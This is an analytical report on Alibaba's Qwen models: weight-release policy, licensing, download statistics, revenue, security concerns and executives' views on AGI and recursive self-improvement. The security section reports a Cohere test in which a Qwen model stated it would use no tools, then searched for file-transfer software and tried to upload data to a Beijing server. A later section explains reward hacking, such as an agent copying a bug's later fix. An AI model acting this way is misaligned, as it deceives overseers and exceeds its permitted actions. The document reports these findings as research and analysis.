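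Alibaba has also sold most of its strongest models only as an online service. AI Central, a newsletter, dates this practice to Qwen3-Max in September 2025, while *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a DeepLearning.AI article, dates it to the first Max model in January 2025. Both dates are probably too late, because LongPort reported test scores for a "Tongyi Qianwen Max" in July 2024 and listed it separately from Alibaba's best open model. The practice was never uniform. For example, the largest model in the April 2025 Qwen3 release, with 235 billion parameters, was open.

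Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model with downloadable weights, but the free version does less than the paid one. The free version accepts only text, not images or video, and users can't switch off its reasoning to get a quicker answer. On the download page, the Qwen team lists a standard context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) of 262,144 tokens. Users can extend it to about a million, the default for paying customers.

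The model also has its own licence. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit Qwen. A company that sells access to the model, or an AI work assistant based on it, needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $50 million a year. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) notes that companies using the model internally don't need this agreement.

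*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba released its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November with closed weights. The company said it would open the small and medium Qwen4 models in turn, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. Liu had said in September that a 27-billion-parameter version had priority, but the model Alibaba opened on 4 December had 35 billion parameters, about three billion of them active at a time. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that this model is licensed under Apache 2.0 and accepts images and video, so Alibaba did not strip it down as it had Qwen3.8-Max.

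As of early December 2026, Alibaba's flagship is closed, and the largest Qwen model anyone can download is a text-only version of the previous flagship. Alibaba's phrase "developer-friendly sizes", quoted by AI Central, describes the policy better than "the most open cloud".

This is awkward for Zhou and Liu, because the models that only a few companies can afford to train are the ones Alibaba is most likely to keep closed. But hardly anyone outside a large company could run a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and a model that runs on a laptop probably does more for ordinary developers.

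Competition may explain the changes of policy better than principle does. In the 2025 interview, LatePost asked Zhou about a remark by Harry Shum, his former colleague at Microsoft, that whoever is first stays closed and whoever is second opens up. The release of Qwen3.8-Max fits this fairly well, since the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai had been trading the lead among open models while Alibaba held back its best ones. Qwen4-Max doesn't fit, because Alibaba closed it without being clearly first. By Alibaba's figures, it narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test, but on another it scored 48.5 against 59.6 for Opus and 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1.

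### What the download figures measure

In August 2026 Alibaba announced that it had released more than 460 open models and that others had made more than 300,000 derivatives (altered versions) of them. It also claimed more than three billion downloads. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported this as the number for the previous six months, while eWeek and, in September, Liu reported it as a total.

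Three billion is more likely to be the total than the six-month increase. CCTV's presenter had put Qwen's downloads at over 700 million in January, so three billion more would have taken the total to at least 3.7 billion. Alibaba's figures imply an increase of roughly 2.3 billion since January, which is still more than three times all the downloads before then.

| Date | Total downloads | Derivatives | Source |
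|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | over 20 million | – | LongPort |
| October 2024 | – | over 80,000 | Pandaily |
| April 2025 | 300 million | over 100,000 | Pandaily |
| January 2026 | over 700 million | about 180,000 | Geopolitechs |
| August 2026 | over 3 billion | over 300,000 | eWeek |

A download is a request for a model's files. One developer may download the same model many times, and automated testing systems can do so on every run. A company may download a model once and then serve millions of customers with it. Download counts therefore don't show how many people use Qwen, how much they use it or whether anyone pays.

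Derivatives are better evidence of serious interest than downloads, because someone had to alter the model, though a student's experiment counts as much as a commercial product. Zhou pointed out that the count includes only versions developers report, so the real number is higher. Between April 2025 and August 2026, downloads grew tenfold and derivatives threefold, so much of the growth in downloads seems to come from people or automated systems downloading models without publishing anything based on them.

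Rai also cites Hugging Face's 2026 counts of 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba's total covers several years and includes downloads from its own platform, ModelScope, so the comparison exaggerates Alibaba's lead, though the lead is probably real. In its report, Hugging Face called Qwen part of developers' "default workflow" for choosing models to adapt.

### From free models to cloud revenue

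Alibaba's business argument is that free models attract developers to build on them, and some of those developers then rent computing power from Alibaba Cloud.

There is good evidence that free weights attract developers, who build on them. Qian Dongqi, chairman of the robot-vacuum maker Ecovacs, told CCTV that his company relied on Qwen because it could modify the model, run it locally and keep costs down. Wang Qian, who runs a robotics start-up, said he needed open models because he could not build a closed model into his own. DeepSeek trained some of the small versions of its R1 model from Qwen. Alibaba chose the Qwen3 sizes with such users in mind. Zhou recommended the four-billion-parameter model for phones, the eight-billion for PCs and cars, and the 32-billion for large commercial deployments.

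The evidence that these developers become cloud customers is much weaker. Zhou reported in July 2024 that downloads had doubled in two months while business customers of the Bailian platform had risen from 90,000 to 230,000. But Alibaba had cut its model prices in May, by 97% for its flagship, and Zhou linked the new customers to the cut. Lin was talking about potential customers when he mentioned core engineers. Neither man said how many paying customers had started with a free model, and the claim can't be established without that figure.

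Alibaba can still earn money from open models. Zhang Liang, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, said on CCTV that customers with strong technical teams can rent computing power on PAI and run open models there, while others can build agents on Bailian. But customers can also run the models on other companies' servers. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support on the servers of a US-based provider, and one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that congressional investigators found Airbnb had paid no Chinese developer. Alibaba therefore earned nothing directly from Airbnb's use of Qwen.

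In March 2026, Zhang cited analysts who said that openness had limited Alibaba's income from selling access to its models. Alibaba seems to share this concern, since the strictest rule in the Qwen3.8-Max licence applies to companies that would sell the model in competition with Alibaba Cloud. A company like Airbnb, which uses a model for its own customer support rather than selling access to it, would probably never come under the $50 million rule. eWeek therefore overstates the case when it says Alibaba is deliberately using the free 27-billion-parameter model to attract developers so that successful companies later pay for Max.

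Zhou's reply about the risk of staying closed is the best answer to the revenue objection, but a company could accept it and still sell its flagship. If open models soon catch up with closed ones, the company can charge for its best model only while the lead lasts. In the meantime, it loses less revenue by giving away its smaller models than by giving away its best one.

### Security and misuse

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, published a report calling American companies' reliance on Chinese open models a security risk. They compared the models to equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, which American networks bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great expense. Two of the report's five findings are that Chinese models can behave differently in ways "ordinary evaluations may not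 detect", and that China is using open models to make other countries dependent and has begun to make money from this (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report's case studies give the second finding little support, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing.

Companies that run an open model on their own servers don't have to send customers' data to China, but an agent with access to tools may still do something its owner didn't ask for. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere, a rival of Alibaba, reported that the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had done this during a security test. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, then searched the test machine for file-transfer software and tried to upload a short placeholder text to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. Cohere's test environment blocked the attempt.

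Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) adds that this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's calls, and that a second run of the same task went normally. Researchers who spoke to TechCrunch thought it was a quirk of training rather than espionage. That seems more likely, since the behaviour was so rare and the text was worthless. Cohere could not tell which it was, and outsiders probably can't find out without the training data. Alibaba was not immediately available for comment, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). There is also no known reply from Zhou, Liu or Eddie Wu to the congressional report.

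Misuse is a separate problem. Once Alibaba has released a model's weights, it can't recall them, and users can train away the model's safeguards. Alibaba's *Our Approach* places responsibility in "higher-risk or regulated settings" on the organisations that use Qwen. This is reasonable for a bank or a hospital, but it offers no protection against someone who wants to do harm. For Qwen4-Max, Alibaba said it had removed training data meant to improve hacking skills and had added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But Qwen4-Max is closed, so Alibaba can also monitor its use and cut off users.

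Zhou, Lin and Liu have apparently not addressed the misuse of released weights in public. On 4 December TechNode reported that DeepSeek had set safety conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable model. Qwen's leaders do not appear to have proposed similar conditions.

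## What Alibaba's AI leaders say about AGI, superintelligence and risk

Alibaba's leaders have said much more about how capable AI will become than about how it could go wrong. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far exceeds them. Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which can then do more of that work. Eddie Wu treats all three as stages in a single progression. Zhou Jingren treats AGI as a set of abilities to build, while Lin Junyang mostly asks what problems it would solve.

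### Zhou Jingren's route to AGI

Wu said on an earnings call in February 2025 that Alibaba's primary goal was now to pursue AGI. When LatePost raised this with Zhou that April, in the Qwen3 interview that Pandaily translated, he rejected the idea that Alibaba had suddenly changed course. He said the company had been building large multimodal models since 2019, partly because understanding a product on Taobao requires combining its pictures, description and reviews.

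Zhou said AGI would need several abilities at once, including handling images and sound, using tools and learning continuously, but he didn't define it formally. He said a company couldn't wait until one of these abilities was proven before starting on the others. Continuous learning is probably the furthest from current practice, because developers normally train a model, release it with fixed parameters and train again to update it. Zhou wanted models that learn while in use and eventually correct themselves. He didn't go further than this on self-improvement, and he didn't connect it with superintelligence.

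Zhou also disagreed with the many people in the industry who thought OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, had opened a new paradigm. He called this reasoning a capability, because its main techniques already existed, and reserved the word "paradigm" for a change in the whole method of training base models. He also didn't think pre-training had reached its limit, since developers still had large amounts of unused visual data. His account is sensible but hard to test, because he gave no date for AGI and no way to recognise it.

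### Eddie Wu's three stages

Wu was much bolder at the Apsara Conference on 24 September 2025. ChinaTalk's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025) called his speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted ASI. In the full translation, Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Wu describes AGI as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities, whose goal is to free people from 80% of routine work. ASI would surpass human cognition and improve itself. He divided the path to it into three stages:

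- In "Emergence of Intelligence", models learn from humans, mainly from the text of the internet.
- In "Autonomous Action", they assist humans by breaking a goal into steps, using tools and writing software. Wu placed the present here.
- In "Self-Iteration", they surpass humans.

Wu said AI must meet two conditions to self-iterate. The first is access to raw data from the physical world, not just people's summaries of it. He gave the example of a car company, where AI now sees customer surveys but could design a better car if it had all the data from the vehicles. The second is learning by itself, which for Wu includes building its own training infrastructure and upgrading its own architecture. This is recursive self-improvement, though he didn't use the term in that speech.

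The need for physical data is also the weak point in Wu's forecast. He noted that AI had advanced fastest in mathematics, coding and content creation, where people have already written down the relevant knowledge. That progress is weaker evidence about fields where people have to build and test things. Lin later made a similar point about drug discovery, where even a very good prediction has to be tested in slow laboratory experiments.

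In September, Wu said that achieving AGI looked inevitable. According to Zhang (2025), he told a conference in Wuzhen in November that AGI was already a reality, and named the stages emergence, AGI and ASI. Most likely he had relabelled the middle stage, since he had already said the world was in it. But a model that can use tools doesn't necessarily have human-like general abilities, so the November claim seems to set a lower bar for AGI.

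Wu also used the September speech to argue for buying computing power. He predicted that only five or six giant cloud platforms would survive worldwide, and he reaffirmed a three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan on AI infrastructure. As chief executive of a cloud company, he has an interest in such a forecast, though that doesn't make it false. The company's own English account of the conference (Alibaba, 2025) covers the spending and the products but doesn't mention ASI or the three stages.

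### Lin Junyang on China's chances

Lin was more cautious at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, two months before he left Alibaba. When the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, Lin said 20% and added that this was "already very optimistic", according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

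His main reason was computing power. He thought the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much as China, and that the way companies used it widened the gap. OpenAI and others put a huge amount into research on the next generation of models, while his own side used most of what it had to meet existing commitments. If an American laboratory has ten times the computing power of a Chinese one and uses half of it for research, while the Chinese laboratory can spare only a tenth of its own, the American laboratory has fifty times as much for research.

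Lin also saw scarcity as an advantage because it forces engineers to fit algorithms and hardware together more closely. He felt he had missed a chance to do this in 2021, when Alibaba's chip team asked him whether models would still use the Transformer, the standard architecture of language models, three years later. The team needed that long to bring out a chip. He replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. The Transformer remained standard, and he wished he had pushed the chip team harder.

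Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought China's chances were quite high, because Chinese teams quickly reproduce and often improve on what others have shown is possible. But he agreed that too few bet on unproven ideas. Copying quickly can keep a company close to the leader without ever putting it ahead, so Lin's lower estimate seems the better answer to the moderator's question.

The evidence since January mostly supports Lin, though his forecast period doesn't end until sometime between 2029 and 2031. Qwen's flagship ranked only seventh on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index in September, and its successor didn't clearly take the lead. But Lin's question was about any Chinese company, not just Alibaba, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 beat Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test.

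Alibaba is trying to close the gap in computing power. Its capital spending rose 75% in a year to about 67.7 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, according to 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026). Wu wants its data centres to exceed 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, after Lin's period ends. In November 2026 Wu also said that Alibaba's own chips were training the next Qwen. This would be progress, since in early 2025 Alibaba was using them for smaller models. But it doesn't show how many chips Alibaba has, or how many its researchers get. In March those researchers were still complaining of a shortage.

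### Lin's essay on agentic thinking

On 26 March, about three weeks after announcing his resignation, Lin published *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. 正见TrueView didn't find its ideas especially new and attributed much of the interest in it to Lin being the author. The piece is still the most detailed public explanation of what went wrong with a Qwen design by any of Alibaba's AI leaders.

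At the start of 2025, the Qwen team wanted one model that could answer immediately or reason at length, and ideally switch between the two automatically. Qwen3 offered both modes, with a "thinking budget" that capped how many tokens it could use for reasoning. In post-training, the team first trained the model on long chains of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and then combined the two modes.

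Lin writes that the data was the hard part. A company extracting dates from ten thousand invoices wants them in the right format, quickly and cheaply, while someone with a difficult proof wants the model to try several approaches and check its work. Examples that teach one behavior can weaken the other, because the same parameters have to produce both. Lin says that a carelessly mixed dataset makes the reasoning bloated and indecisive, and the quick answers less reliable and more expensive. Zhou had described the same problem in 2025 as making one model learn two different output distributions.

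Lin admits that the team "did not get everything right". The 2507 versions of Qwen3, released later in 2025, came as separate Instruct and Thinking models, in sizes of 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. Months earlier, Zhou had called hybrid models an important trend. Many business customers wanted cheap, predictable answers for large batches of work and gained little from a combined model. Splitting the models also let the team solve each mode's training problems separately.

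Lin still thinks merging is right in principle, provided the model can vary its effort smoothly rather than just switch between two modes. The 2507 split shows what suited Qwen's data and customers at the time. It doesn't show that merging can't work, since Anthropic, Zhipu and DeepSeek all released hybrid models.

The rest of the essay is about training agents. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model answers a problem and a program returns a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training raises the average reward. Each attempt is largely self-contained, and the program that checks the answers stays the same.

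An agent has to act several times and respond to what happens. In standard notation, which Lin doesn't use, it chooses each action as

aₜ ~ π(· | x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where x is the task, a is an action such as running a command, o is what the agent observes afterwards, and π is the model's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each possible next action. The reward may come only at the end. The observations come from browsers, terminals and other software, which can be slow or give incomplete information. The agent therefore also has to learn when to stop thinking and act, and how to change its plan after a failure.

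Training slows down when a coding agent runs its program against a set of tests, because the chips generating its attempts sit idle until the results arrive, and the chips updating the model sit idle until attempts are finished. Lin proposes separating generation from updating so that neither holds up the other. He also wants developers to care as much about the quality of training environments as they used to about the diversity of data.

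Lin calls reward hacking the hardest challenge in training such systems. A model hacks its reward when it scores well without doing the task as intended. With a search tool, it might look up the answers. A coding agent might find a bug's later fix in the project's files and copy it. Lin warns that if the environment has such leaks, the model can appear superhuman while training is teaching it to cheat. More tools make an agent more useful but also give it more ways to cheat. He expects the next serious research problems to include designing environments and evaluators that resist cheating.

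Lin has since said that AGI should be pragmatic, and the essay shows some of what that could mean technically. In it, he judges a model's thinking by whether it sustains useful action rather than by how long or impressive it looks. At AGI-Next, he had similarly said that AGI's appeal lies in solving a problem when a user has looked everywhere for help and found none.

### The roadmap of September 2026

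Wu returned to self-improvement at the Apsara Conference on 22 September 2026. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) reports that he now called recursive self-improvement the specific path to superintelligence. In this process, the model finds its weaknesses from real feedback, designs experiments, builds data, evaluates the results and repeats these steps.

*Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports Wu's prediction that machines could eventually do 1,000 times as much thinking as humans. He said they now do less than 3% as much, which implies growth of more than 33,000 times. There is no standard way to convert a machine's output into an amount of human thought, so the prediction is better read as a claim about future demand for computing than as a measurement. Wu was more careful about current products, and 字母榜 reports that he compared AI coding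 to the electric light of 1882, which replaced something people already had but didn't by itself create a new era.

Wu also said Alibaba planned a model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, according to Reuters' *Alibaba plans AI model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters* (2026). That is roughly two to four times the size of Qwen3.8-Max. Liu Dayiheng, Qwen's new head, presented the roadmap and said Qwen4.5 and Qwen5 were planned at this size, and that adding parameters was still one of the core paths to ASI.

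IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026) reports that Alibaba announced a self-improvement run in which Qwen3.8-Max spent more than a month setting up its own training process, making training data, designing experiments and locating defects. Normally, researchers find a fault in a model, prepare data, train once and release the result, then start the next round themselves. Qwen3.8-Max completed 33 effective rounds, about one a day, and its score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 40 to 45.

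The run shows that Qwen can do much of the routine work of improving a model, over a long period, with little or no help. It doesn't show how much of the five-point gain came from that work. Alibaba's own press release, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026), attributes the gain to both autonomous optimisation and post-training techniques. A fair test would compare the run with what Qwen's engineers could have achieved in the same month with the same chips.

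There is also no evidence that the process was speeding up. In the strong sense of recursive improvement, each better version makes the next round more productive, and one score before and one after can't show that. In January Lin had suggested that training AI might become a standardised process and that an automated researcher might not need much self-learning. The run looks more like what Lin described than like the system Wu described in 2025, which would keep learning from every interaction with the world.

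Alibaba's hardware results are easier to interpret because engineers can measure speed, area and power directly. Qwen3.8 adapted software for running a new model to an Alibaba graphics chip it had not previously encountered, and raised output by 96%. In a separate experiment, it worked for over 60 hours on the design of one chip component, reducing its area by 42% and its power consumption by 59.5%. Both experiments are also the kind of joint work on models and chips that Lin regretted missing in 2021.

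Liu said that self-improvement had only begun to enter training, inference and the joint design of chips and models. 字母榜 adds that it was not yet a mature process that could run entirely without people. 字母榜 also writes that people took "almost" no part in the run, while 李 and IT168 write that they took none.

### What they have said about safety

Lin gave the clearest warning in the longer transcript of AGI-Next, Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. ChinaTalk's abridged translation omits it. He imagined agents that respond to their surroundings and decide for themselves what to do. He considered their "behavioral safety" a bigger problem than the content models generate. His extreme example was an AI throwing a bomb into a conference venue. He compared the task to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities.

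Lin didn't explain how to give a model those values, and he still called self-learning with real agency a critical next step. But Cohere's test later showed that his worry is practical, when a Qwen model tried to reach a server in Beijing without being asked.

Wu has expressed optimism about ASI. In the 2025 speech, he asked how humans would coexist with it and answered that it would bring a new kind of collaboration, with perhaps the equivalent of 100 graphics chips working for each person. He didn't mention any dangers from ASI or ways to control it. In 2026, according to 李, he said that AI should align with human culture, aesthetics and values, but he was talking about perception and interaction, not about controlling a superintelligent system.

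Zhou and Liu have taken no comparable position. LatePost didn't ask Zhou about safety in the Qwen3 interview, and he didn't raise it. 字母榜's long account of Liu's speech mentions no safeguards on the self-improvement run, but he may have described some that the outlet left out. These omissions don't show that either man dismisses the risks. Jia Yangqing's statements at the launch of Intent Lab addressed the narrower question of whether AI-written software is good enough to use.

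Alibaba's written policy, *Model Governance*, lists six principles, including "Safety and Reliability" and "Trustworthiness and Controllability". It prohibits uses such as fraud, child abuse and promoting terrorism, and it requires a qualified professional to review high-risk medical, legal and financial decisions. Alibaba can suspend a user's access for serious or repeated violations. *Business integrity*, also from Alibaba, reports that Qwen was among the first models to gain enhanced-level certification under China's national standard for generative AI safety.

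These rules mainly concern what people do with Qwen, whereas Lin was worried about what an agent might do on its own. The governance page doesn't mention AGI, ASI or self-improvement. Alibaba comes closer to Lin's concern in a product announcement, Deutsche Börse's *Alibaba Announces Comprehensive Full Stack AI Upgrade for the Agentic Era*, where it promises that safety controls on its Bailian platform will always keep autonomous agents within defined limits. That is a lot to promise, and controls on Bailian can't restrain an agent that runs on someone else's servers.
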